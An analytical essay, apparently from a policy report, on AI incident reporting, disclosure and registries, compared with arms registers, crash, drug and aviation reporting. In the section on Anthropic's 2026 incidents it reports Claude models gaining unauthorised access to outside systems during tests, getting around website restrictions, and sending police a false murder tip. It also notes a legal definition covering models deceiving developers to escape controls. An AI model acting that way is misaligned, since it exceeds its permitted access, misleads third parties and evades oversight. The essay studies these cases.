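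### The redacted evidence

METR published its wider findings on the same day as its review. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They subjectively estimated that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the increase by October 2026.

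Readers can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what was withheld, which is more than they know about most restricted BWC declarations.

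Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and technology, asked Anthropic for the full text. White (2026) declined on the company's behalf on 4 December. White broadly accepts METR's conclusions and concedes that the redactions make its work hard for others to verify, which White calls "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess". Byrne (2026) replied the same day that commercial sensitivity is a reason not to publish the material but doesn't prevent the company from showing it to a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

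Anthropic's reason for withholding details is serious. If AI is speeding up research, disclosing how could speed up research elsewhere. Coe and Vaynman similarly argued that information about weapons can reassure one reader but help a rival. Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by disclosing the details, and outsiders can't tell how much each motive counted. But the risk of helping a rival is a weaker reason to withhold them from a parliamentary committee, which doesn't build AI models, provided that it can keep them secret.

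The reviews are not evidence that Anthropic's reports are less accurate than its competitors'. METR found the problem with the August wording because Anthropic gave it the private version. A company that doesn't let reviewers in can publish a less accurate report and nobody will be able to show that it is, much as governments that never invited health experts had no outside scores to contradict their own.

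### Publication and audit duties in US states

Some of these disclosures are no longer voluntary. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report with the model's intended uses, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law has separate rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

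SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. None of the UN registries has a comparable penalty for a false entry. Proving a violation could still be difficult. A prosecutor would need the internal estimate to show that a phrase like "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading, and might still lose because the statement was true.

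Companies may redact the published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe the kind of information they removed. Companies send summaries of their risk assessments for internally used models to California's emergency services office but not to the public, so state officials can learn things about unreleased models that the companies' websites don't disclose.

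Illinois has gone further with SB 315, signed in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework could find broken promises, which no transparency score can do. But a company that writes its own framework also chooses the standards for its audit, and can make them easier to meet by keeping the thresholds vague.

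## Reports of AI incidents

An AI system in everyday use stays in place long enough for an official to list it. An incident may last a few seconds and leave no trace outside a log file. Before a company can report one, somebody has to notice it, decide that it counts as an incident and be willing to admit it. Some incidents drop out at each step, so the shares multiply:

share recorded = share noticed × share of those classified as incidents × share of those reported

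Suppose a company notices half of its incidents, classifies 80% of those correctly and reports 75% of the correctly classified ones. The record then contains 30% of its incidents (50% × 80% × 75%). A law that made the company report every correctly classified incident would raise the share only to 40%, because the company never noticed most of the missing incidents.

### Incident, hazard or near miss?

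The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) defines an AI incident as an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to one of four kinds of harm:

- injury or damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights
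- harm to property, communities or the environment

A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss, in which luck or quick action prevented the harm, is a hazard under these definitions because nobody was hurt.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents that people submit and editors review. It counts any "alleged harm or near harm" as an incident, including near misses, which the OECD classifies as hazards. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also uses "incident" for events that could have caused harm but didn't. A reader comparing two totals therefore needs to know which definition was used for each.

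The definitions also don't specify how to count a large event. Anthropic's copyright settlement covered roughly 500,000 books, so a database could count it as one incident or as half a million.

The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* has since set out 29 standard criteria for describing an incident, which countries can adapt to their own laws. If several countries used the criteria, their reports would be easier to compare, but the framework doesn't require companies to file reports.

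### Records built from the news

Most public records of AI incidents depend on journalists. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes two of the best known, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, which both draw mainly on news and trade media. In May 2024 AIAAIC had 905 entries and the AI Incident Database had 657, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025). AIAAIC also accepts "controversies", which may explain some of the difference.

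By the time of *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), the AI Incident Database had grown to 1,460 incidents, and the OECD's monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. Most contributors to the AI Incident Database submit incidents they have read about in an article, whereas the OECD monitor uses software to sort through the news. The two also count incidents differently. The monitor sometimes treats a story that combines several events as a single incident, and the database sometimes puts closely related events under one title.

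Researchers have compared the databases' sizes, rules and data fields, but no published study seems to have matched their entries one by one. Going by their totals, even if every incident in the AI Incident Database had its own entry in the OECD monitor, those entries would make up only 16% of the monitor's incidents.

Even if someone measured the overlap between the two databases, it would be a poor basis for a two-source estimate like the one for arms transfers, because both databases depend on the news and miss the same incidents.

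Growth in these databases is also hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database more than doubled in about two years, which could mean more harm, more press interest in AI or more volunteers.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) comes closest to a mirror comparison between news and companies' own accounts. It compares 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed in their filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market. The comparison favors the companies because it matches types of risk. If a bank's filing warns that AI could discriminate, that warning counts as covering a case of discrimination at the bank, even if the filing never mentions the case.

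The study leaves out private companies, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent. It also can't show why an incident is missing from a filing. The incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have chosen not to disclose the cost. Because the incidents come from news coverage, the sample overrepresents large companies in English-speaking countries and omits any incidents that the press missed.

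### Compulsory crash reports

The longest-running compulsory scheme covers cars. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, has required named companies to report certain crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies to driverless systems and to driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a human watches the road. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, even if it had already handed back control.

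Car companies don't always learn of crashes involving their automated systems. Operators of driverless cars usually have detailed sensor data, but most cars with driver assistance belong to private owners. NHTSA warns that manufacturers may learn of a crash late or never, because some models send back little data and some owners don't mention that the system was on.

This can make companies that monitor their cars closely look more dangerous. Suppose two manufacturers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives crash data automatically and learns of 90, while the other relies on owners' complaints and learns of 20. If both obey the order, the first appears to have 4.5 times as many crashes. Readers also can't calculate crash rates from the reports, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel.

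NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025:

- The deadline for the most serious crashes is now five days after the company learns of them. For deaths, hospital cases and crashes involving pedestrians or cyclists, it used to be one day.
- A company with no crashes to declare no longer has to file a monthly report confirming that.
- When several companies share responsibility for a car, only one has to report the crash, unless another has materially different information.
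- Companies can leave out many minor driverless crashes, such as those in which another vehicle hit the driverless car and caused less than $1,000 of damage.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to extend the order for three years, gives the reasons. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends, yet NHTSA often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly about especially serious crashes. Duplicate reports were of little use to investigators and sometimes caused confusion.

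Those are good reasons if the aim is to find dangerous defects, but the changes make it harder to tell whether the reports are complete. Under the old rule, a company that sent nothing for a month had broken the order. Now, as with a government that sends nothing, the company may have had nothing to report or may have failed to report it. Duplicate reports had also given NHTSA two accounts of the same crash, much as the UN arms register has two accounts of the same sale.

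The scheme is cheap for what it produces. The order names 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,574 reports a year, including 445 updates to earlier ones. It estimates that each report takes a company two hours, for a total labour cost of about $2.4 million a year. A government analyst screens each report, usually in about 15 minutes.

NHTSA publishes the reports monthly, largely as companies wrote them. Companies can ask the agency to withhold which version of the driving system the car was using, whether the car was operating in the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Without those details, outsiders can count the crashes but will struggle to work out what caused them.

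### Cruise's missing sentence and Tesla's late reports

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA but left out the dragging.

The report described a real crash but was badly misleading because it omitted the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to rely on a video of the crash in meetings with officials instead of explaining what it showed, and that poor internet connections had interfered with the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and it suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

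Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. That November it admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. California's utilities regulator imposed another $112,500 penalty. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the business. Losing its permits did Cruise far more damage, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

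The response depended on physical evidence and on several agencies with the power to act. A false account of a chatbot's advice to one user would be harder to disprove if only the company had a record of the conversation.

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had filed many reports several months or more after the crashes. The order at the time required companies to report a crash within one to five days of learning of it. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. The explanation is plausible, but a regulator can't confirm it without the company's internal records, because the reports themselves don't establish when the company first knew of a crash.

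### Drug side effects

Doctors have reported suspected side effects of medicines for decades, so researchers know much more about what goes unreported. A 2006 review by Hazell and Shakir covered 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects researchers detected in hospitals and general practices with those that reached official reporting systems. In the typical study, 94% went unreported. The middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%, according to a summary in *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms*.

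That range matters when estimating the true number of side effects from the reports. A regulator's 1,000 reports would represent about 6,000 side effects if 82% are missing, but 50,000 if 98% are.

Even serious drug reactions usually go unreported. For specific combinations of a drug and a serious reaction, the median unreported share was still 85%. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Of 674 cases over six years, only 4% reached the national monitoring programme. A doctor can hardly overlook this condition, so most of those cases must have been lost at the later steps, when someone had to link the reaction to a drug and report it.

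A study at one Australian hospital found a higher reporting rate, with reports on file for 71.6% of 81 patients who had severe skin reactions to drugs. But the sample was small, and the hospital may have been better organised than most.

The 94% figure doesn't apply directly to AI. It mostly describes voluntary reporting by busy doctors, whereas an AI developer may have automatic logs and a legal duty to report. A developer also has more to lose from a report than a doctor who prescribed someone else's product. Drug companies are a closer comparison, and *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites documented cases of them disguising the nature of reactions they reported to regulators.

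Rising totals are ambiguous here too. Serious drug reactions reported to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than the number of outpatient prescriptions.

### Why pilots report their own mistakes

Aviation has been far better at getting people to admit mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had narrowly avoided the same accident six weeks earlier and told their employer, but the warning didn't reach the crew that crashed.

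The US aviation regulator set up a reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were wary of admitting mistakes to a regulator that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over handling the reports. NASA removes names and identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who files within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension for an unintentional violation, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. The scheme has collected more than two million reports.

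Pilots therefore gain something by reporting, even if nobody else reads the report.

The AI Incident Database was modeled on aviation incident reporting, according to *From Incidents to Insights*, and has a similar aim. But it gets most of its information from people who read about an incident afterwards, whereas aviation's scheme relies on the people who were in the cockpit.

Confidentiality might not encourage an AI company to report incidents as it does a pilot. In aviation it protects individuals, who can lose their livelihood over one mistake. A company worries about lawsuits, customers and competitors as well as regulators. Engineers inside AI companies are the nearest equivalent to pilots, and a scheme that took reports directly from them would not depend on whether their employer was willing to file.

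Confidentiality also makes incident reports less useful to the public. Wei and Heim, who examined reporting in nine safety-critical industries, treat a scheme's purpose and its reporters' anonymity as separate design choices, but the two affect each other. A confidential scheme can help companies learn from each other's near misses, but the public can't use it to find out which company keeps having them. Nobody can tell from NASA's reports how often a mistake happens, either, because the number of pilots who chose not to report one is unknown.

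### Deadlines that start when the company knows

Several governments now require AI developers or suppliers to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Main deadline | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident occurred |
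| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The supplier becomes aware of the incident |

Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California. In New York, they can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The European Commission has proposed postponing the high-risk rules, which could delay the EU duty in the table. Since August 2025, a separate EU duty has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

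None of the deadlines in the table limits how long a company can take to notice an incident. A developer with poor monitoring could discover one after a year, report it two days later and comply with all three deadlines. In New York, the 72 hours also don't begin until the developer has decided that the event counts as an incident.

California's definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such deception. A company could have hundreds of smaller incidents without having to report any. Reports go confidentially to the state's emergency services office,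 and the public gets a yearly summary that omits the companies' names.

### How long Anthropic's incidents took to come out

Anthropic disclosed several incidents in 2026 that don't appear to meet California's definition, since nobody was hurt. The disclosures are useful because they include some of the dates that most incident reports leave out.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during security tests. According to its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the tests were connected to the internet by mistake, and Claude had been told it was in a simulation. Anthropic found the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. In August it found a fourth case, from January, in transcripts the first scan had missed.

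In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less severe behaviour, mostly models getting around restrictions on real websites. In one case, a model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

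| Incident | Happened | Found | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three cases of unauthorised access | April–July 2026 | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Fourth case of unauthorised access | January 2026 | August | 9 September |
| False tip to police | 18 July 2026 | By 7 October | To police on 7 October, to the public on 9 October |

The fourth case took at least six months to find and less than six weeks to disclose, so most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about it. A shorter legal deadline would have made little difference, but a better first search could have found the case in July.

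Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't hear about the tip for 81 days and called the delay "unacceptable". The dates in the table don't show how much of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. If Anthropic found the tip in early October, its monitoring was slow, but if it found the tip in July, it was slow to tell the people affected. These problems have different remedies, so a useful incident report needs to state when the incident happened, when the company noticed it and when it told the people affected.

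The tip also shows why classification is difficult. Anthropic had told the model not to log in to websites or buy anything, but its instructions did not rule out submitting forms. A monitor that checked only for broken instructions might therefore have missed the tip. The police website marked it as spam and nobody investigated it, so it could count as a hazard under the OECD's definitions. But the police department might see a false report to a murder inquiry as harm in itself.

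No news-based database could have recorded Claude's false tip before October. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them, and then found it in their own records. Even after a disclosure, the date of a database entry can differ from when the events happened. An OECD entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), is dated 1 September but covers events between April and July, so counting incidents by entry date would put them in the wrong month.

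Anthropic found the fourth case after coming across the missing transcripts while assembling material for an outside review by METR. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That is better evidence than the first search provided, but it has limits. The first scan would have missed any incident that left no sign of internet access in the transcript, and Claude may have overlooked behaviour that a human would have considered serious. Readers also have to trust Anthropic's judgement of severity. The October report withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't ask most of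 them for their own accounts.

OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" model behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Each company's total depends partly on how many transcripts it searched, what it searched for and which findings it chose to publish, so comparing OpenAI's number with Anthropic's would not show whose models behave worse.

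## A register of military AI, and the limits of the comparison with arms

The UN registries are a good guide to AI registers only if reporting a weapon and reporting an AI system are alike in the ways that matter. The argument from one to the other needs five things to be true:

- Officials can count the things they report.
- The reporter knows what it has.
- Someone else can see part of it.
- Reporting brings the reporter some benefit.
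- Reporters in both fields have the same motives.

A tank, a germ laboratory and an AI model meet these conditions to very different degrees, and the model does not rank last on all of them.

### Counting, knowing and seeing

Two officials using the arms register's definition of a tank will usually count the same number of tanks. They can also count laboratories, although a laboratory's research can change completely while its entry stays the same. AI, however, has no universally agreed definition, according to the United Nations' *Current developments in science and technology* (2025).

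Governments disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report that India, Japan and Singapore would define only weapons that identify, select and engage targets as autonomous, because a looser definition might cover guided missiles. Most other states think selecting a target already involves identifying it.

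A missing definition need not prevent reporting. Diplomats at a UNIDIR workshop pointed out that states had developed confidence-building measures for outer space without defining a space weapon (Puscas, 2024, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*). But many of those measures concern behaviour, such as giving notice of a launch, which a state can do without counting anything.

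The results of a register of AI systems depend on what it counts. Suppose an army licenses one model, and 40 of its units each put it to the same five uses. The army could truthfully report one model, five uses or 200 local deployments. If it declares only three of the five uses, its return is 100% complete in a register that counts models but 60% complete in one that counts uses.

Timing is also harder for a register of military AI. Reports to the arms register are due five months after the year ends, a delay that matters little for a tank. If a developer updates a model every week, the version in use on 31 December will be 21 updates old by 31 May. Software can also change weapons after delivery. According to the same UN document, electronic jamming is leading armed forces to put more AI into drones so that the drones depend less on radio links. A country could import remotely piloted drones,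 report them correctly and later make them autonomous, and the register's count would stay the same.

A defence ministry generally knows how many tanks it has. Biological declarations are less reliable, and Puscas notes that governments sometimes file incorrect ones because they are short of time or their agencies fail to coordinate. AI use is harder still to declare accurately, because a supplier can add AI to software that an agency already uses, and employees can consult a chatbot without telling anyone. A developer that releases a model's weights can't know everyone who runs a copy.

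Outsiders can photograph a tank from a satellite, and its seller also knows about it. Satellite images can show a laboratory but not the purpose of the work inside, and they cannot show a copy of a model on a server. However, anyone can question a public chatbot as often as they like, whereas no foreign government can run experiments in a rival's germ laboratory. Some of a developer's claims about a public model are therefore easier to test than almost anything in a BWC declaration. Outsiders cannot test military models, or models that a company uses only internally, in this way.

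### Benefits and motives

The clearest benefit of reporting military AI would come from incident notices. If a malfunctioning drone strays across a border, its owner wants the neighbour to know that it wasn't an attack. But a government that sent the drone deliberately would offer the same explanation, so the notice is reassuring only if the neighbour can check some of the details.

Defence ministries would probably have the same reasons not to report fully to an AI register as to the UN registries, including secrecy, a heavy workload and doubt that anyone reads the entries. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) adds that AI's civilian uses and strategic value encourage governments to think they must trade security against legal and ethical aims. Companies have other motives because they can lose customers or face court fines.

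With so many differences, the UN registries' figures can't serve as forecasts for AI. The 42% match rate for arms transfers in 1997, for example, is no reason to expect 42% for AI sales. But in registers of software as well as weapons, false and missing entries persist when nobody else can see the facts, or when those who can see them have no reason to object.

### Sales with two parties, research with one

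Some AI disclosures resemble reports of arms transfers because a second party also knows about the event. Others resemble reports of biological research, where only one organization knows the facts and the same work can serve peaceful or harmful ends.

| What is disclosed | Who else could report it | Closest UN registry |
|---|---|---|
| Sale of an AI system to an agency or army | The other party to the contract | Arms register |
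| Harm to a customer or bystander | The person harmed, if they know AI was involved | Arms register, with gaps |
| A developer's own safety tests | Outside testers, if the developer gives them access | BWC declarations |
| Internal use of an unreleased model | Employees | BWC declarations |
| Use of copies of a model with public weights | Nobody sees all of it | Neither |

A mirror comparison of AI sales, which would check suppliers' lists of public customers against agencies' lists of systems, could have caught some of the omissions in California's first inventory. But it would confirm only the sale. A tank's purpose is fairly obvious, while an army could use the same language model to summarise reports or to recommend targets, and the supplier may not know which.

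The two entries may not be independent either. Arguello, in *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, warns that states can import dependency along with military AI. A buyer that depends on its supplier to explain the system may copy the supplier's description into its own return, and the entries would then match even if the description was wrong. The auditability that Arguello emphasizes would help, because a buyer that can examine a system's records has its own evidence to report.

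### Proposals for military declarations

A register in which states report their own military AI would be the closest equivalent to the UN registries, and researchers have suggested several versions. In 2021, the American think tank CNAS proposed confidence-building measures, which generally rely on transparency, notification and monitoring. In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto suggests drawing on an OSCE agreement under which states exchange military information every year, announce large exercises and accept inspections. *Trust by Design* (2025) calls for incident notification protocols and joint verification, notably between the United States and China.

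Puscas suggests that states could begin with a single-purpose measure, such as a database of incidents. At the UNIDIR workshop in May 2024, delegates scored possible measures from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for likely impact.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice on testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
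| Hold talks between armed forces on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

The group was small, and Puscas treats its scores as illustrative. Still, the most acceptable measure was a promise to write down intentions, which commits a government to disclosing very little about what its forces do. None of the measures was an inventory of AI systems in use, so the survey can't show whether governments would accept one.

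Governments' own initiatives are similarly cautious. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from November 2023, commits its endorsers to releasing appropriate information about how they carry it out, but each endorser decides what is appropriate. The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on military AI the same year. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 80 states represented signed the recommendations, according to Ermert (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The recommendations asked governments to document decisions so that responsibility for automated weapons remains traceable, but a government could do this without publishing its records.

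In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on military AI. A year later it passed a second resolution, 80/58, by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia were among the five. The second resolution arranged three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026 and asked UNODA to send a factual summary to the Assembly's disarmament committee.

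*UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (Klare, 2026) describes talks that ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting to voluntary exchanges of information. Participants broadly agreed only that more talks would be useful. Russia rejected any binding measure, and the United States didn't attend. That autumn the UN adopted a resolution on military AI for the third year running, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (2026), on the South Korean government's website.

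### What states have reported so far

None of these efforts is known to have produced a list of the AI systems that any country's armed forces use. In response to the first resolution, 31 of the UN's 193 members (16%) sent the Secretary-General their views on the opportunities and risks of military AI and on what to do next. As with the arms register, far more governments vote for transparency than submit anything. A similar request about autonomous weapons in 2024 had drawn replies from 73 states. Bruun and colleagues suggest that states have more capacity to address autonomous weapons, or at least more developed positions on them.

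A growing number of states have published strategies for AI in defence. These usually set out principles on safety, testing and responsible use, so they resemble the BWC form on national laws more than the forms on laboratories. The arms register is probably the closest thing to an international record of military AI, because its two aircraft categories include armed drones. But governments have to report only how many they transferred, so a drone steered by a pilot on the ground is counted the same way as one that finds its own targets.

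Even a complete list could be uninformative. Klare reports that American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026. A register that counted systems would list Maven as one entry, the same as a program that schedules truck repairs at a single base.

Coverage would be a problem from the start, because the register would leave out the United States and Russia, which together accounted for 42% of world military spending in 2024, according to SIPRI. The United States may well account for a larger share of military AI than of military spending. *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), a Just Security analysis republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, describes the June exchanges as a possible step towards one permanent forum, but predicts that the great powers' reluctance will make this difficult.

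### The Advisory Board's interim findings

The UN Secretary-General's board of outside experts on disarmament is working on confidence-building measures in 2026 and 2027. Its interim findings appeared in July 2026 in the United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026), and its full recommendations are due in June 2027.

The Board found that measures tend to lose participants when they aren't part of a broader framework. It cites the fluctuating participation in the military expenditure report and, by contrast, the arms register, whose links with the Arms Trade Treaty have helped it keep its value. The reuse of treaty reports supports this finding. But BWC declarations were part of a treaty even in the years when few members filed them, so a framework isn't enough by itself. The Board also recognises that a measure can weaken when governments abandon the agreement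 it is linked to.

The Board's most far-reaching conclusion is that transparency alone is no longer enough to ensure accountability. It contrasts an earlier period, when people saw openness as an effective safeguard, with today's contested narratives and abundant information. The Soviet and South African declarations suggest that openness was never enough unless someone was able and willing to act on a false entry.

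The Board lists voluntary declarations, incident notices, crisis communication channels and shared terminology as practical options for military AI, and expects them to remain non-binding for now. The Board would treat AI as part of a larger system of people, organizations and machines, not as a separate weapon. This fits the way armies use AI, but it makes a register entry harder to define, since a change in training or command could matter as much as a change in the software.

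The Board leaves open whether such measures should address safety risks (such as malfunctions), security risks or both, which actors they should apply to, and what outcomes they should prevent. Until governments decide these questions, nobody can calculate participation or completeness, because both depend on who should report and what they should include. The Board also warns of a two-tier system in which states with less technical capacity can't carry out some of the measures.

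The Board's options overlap heavily with those in Puscas's study, but this is weak confirmation because Puscas briefed the Board on the subject and UNIDIR's director is a member.

### Can courts and investors keep companies honest?

The Board wants incentives for private companies to take part. Companies may respond to pressures that governments can ignore, such as court fines, investors selling their shares, and customers leaving. South Africa omitted Project Coast without penalty, but Cruise lost its permits after it left out the worst part of a crash. On this view, self-reporting would work better among AI developers than the UN registries suggest.

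Liability also gives companies a reason to withhold information. Some New York employers paid for bias audits and then declined to post them. AI developers, who can face copyright suits over their training data, disclose little about it. Pilots, by contrast, report their mistakes to a scheme that protects them from some penalties.

Simple arithmetic shows when each effect wins. Suppose that disclosing an incident costs a company D in lawsuits and lost business. If it says nothing, outsiders find out anyway with probability q, and the company then pays D plus a further cost P for having hidden the incident. Disclosure is cheaper when:

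D < q × (D + P), so q > D / (D + P)

If D is $10 million and P is $1 million, the company saves money by disclosing only if the chance of discovery is above 91%. If P is $90 million, the chance need only be above 10%. Both sides of the argument are therefore right about different rules: lawsuits over the harm itself discourage disclosure by raising D, while penalties for concealment encourage it by raising P. Aviation's scheme encourages disclosure by lowering D.

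The calculation leaves out any trust a company gains by being open. P also includes more than fines, since Cruise lost its permits. Investors may add to P because they can sue over misleading statements. Anthropic's amended securities filing was clearer about its automated research threshold than the first one, which could be explained by fear of such suits or by METR's published criticism.

The chance of discovery, q, depends largely on whether a second party knows the facts. It is high when a driverless car injures someone in a city street and low when a developer runs a disappointing safety test in private. Courts and investors are therefore much more useful for disclosures that resemble arms sales than for those that resemble biological research. Companies that supply AI to armed forces are an even harder case, because the customer who could contradict them may also forbid them to disclose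 anything.

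## How to design a registry of AI deployments and incidents

AI systems will always be harder to count than tanks, but a registry's designers can decide what counts as one entry, who else must report the same facts, and what an official must do before reporting that there is nothing to declare. The failures of existing registries suggest better ways to make those choices, though these usually require more work, more money or less secrecy.

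### Separate rules for deployments and incidents

A legal duty to register AI deployments can work because an organisation has usually paid for the system it uses, so an auditor can later find a contract or an invoice. Incidents leave no such paperwork, and the person who knows most about one may have caused it. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems try both to hold people accountable and to learn from their mistakes, because the prospect of a fine deters those who could explain what went wrong.

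Separate registers for deployments and incidents would avoid this conflict. Organisations would have to list their deployments in the first and could be fined for omitting any. In the incident register, companies would have to report serious harm, while employees and users could confidentially report anything, including near misses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends a similar mix of compulsory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. The EU's aviation rules (Regulation 376/2014) also require reports and protect the people who make them.

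Protection alone may attract few reports. The American rail regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting scheme, including having NASA run it, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, according to Wei and Heim. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests that regulators encourage AI companies to take part by being more lenient with those that disclose near misses.

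People who report incidents also need to trust whoever receives the reports. In October 2026 a White House task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior official in the US Department of War, to work out how AI companies should report incidents to the government, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Michael's department also buys AI, so an engineer might hesitate to report a customer's problem to it. A body that cannot award contracts or punish would be a safer choice for confidential reports.

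Keeping deployments and incidents in separate registers makes it harder to calculate incident rates. If each incident entry includes the deployment's ID number, staff can compare incidents with the amount of use. But that number could identify an employee who reported in confidence, so in those cases only registry staff should see it.

### What existing proposals would register

The most detailed plan is for a register of models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register a model before releasing it to the public if it exceeds any of several thresholds, such as 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Developers would disclose the model's size, training data, test results and monitoring, but they wouldn't have to run new tests or meet any standard. Hadfield, a co-author of the plan, describes its aim in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative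 AI Governance* (2026) as making models visible to the government, not the public. The plan leaves out models that companies use only internally, although such models provided some of the most important evidence in METR's review of Anthropic.

Hadfield also proposes registering AI agents, so that people who deal with one can find out whom to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme by the legal scholar Werbach in which each entry would list the agent's function, the organisation responsible for it, the data it can access and how independently it acts. Those who register would gain legal protections, which the UN registries don't offer.

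The United States and Estonia are discussing draft plans to register AI agents. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Warner (2026) released a draft AI AGENT Act that would create a registry of trusted agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The draft would require agents to record what they do for a user in real time and let the user see the records, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Estonia's plan would give a person a code that distinguishes them from an agent acting for them. Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports that the government has narrowed the plan to one agent per person, leaving out companies for now.

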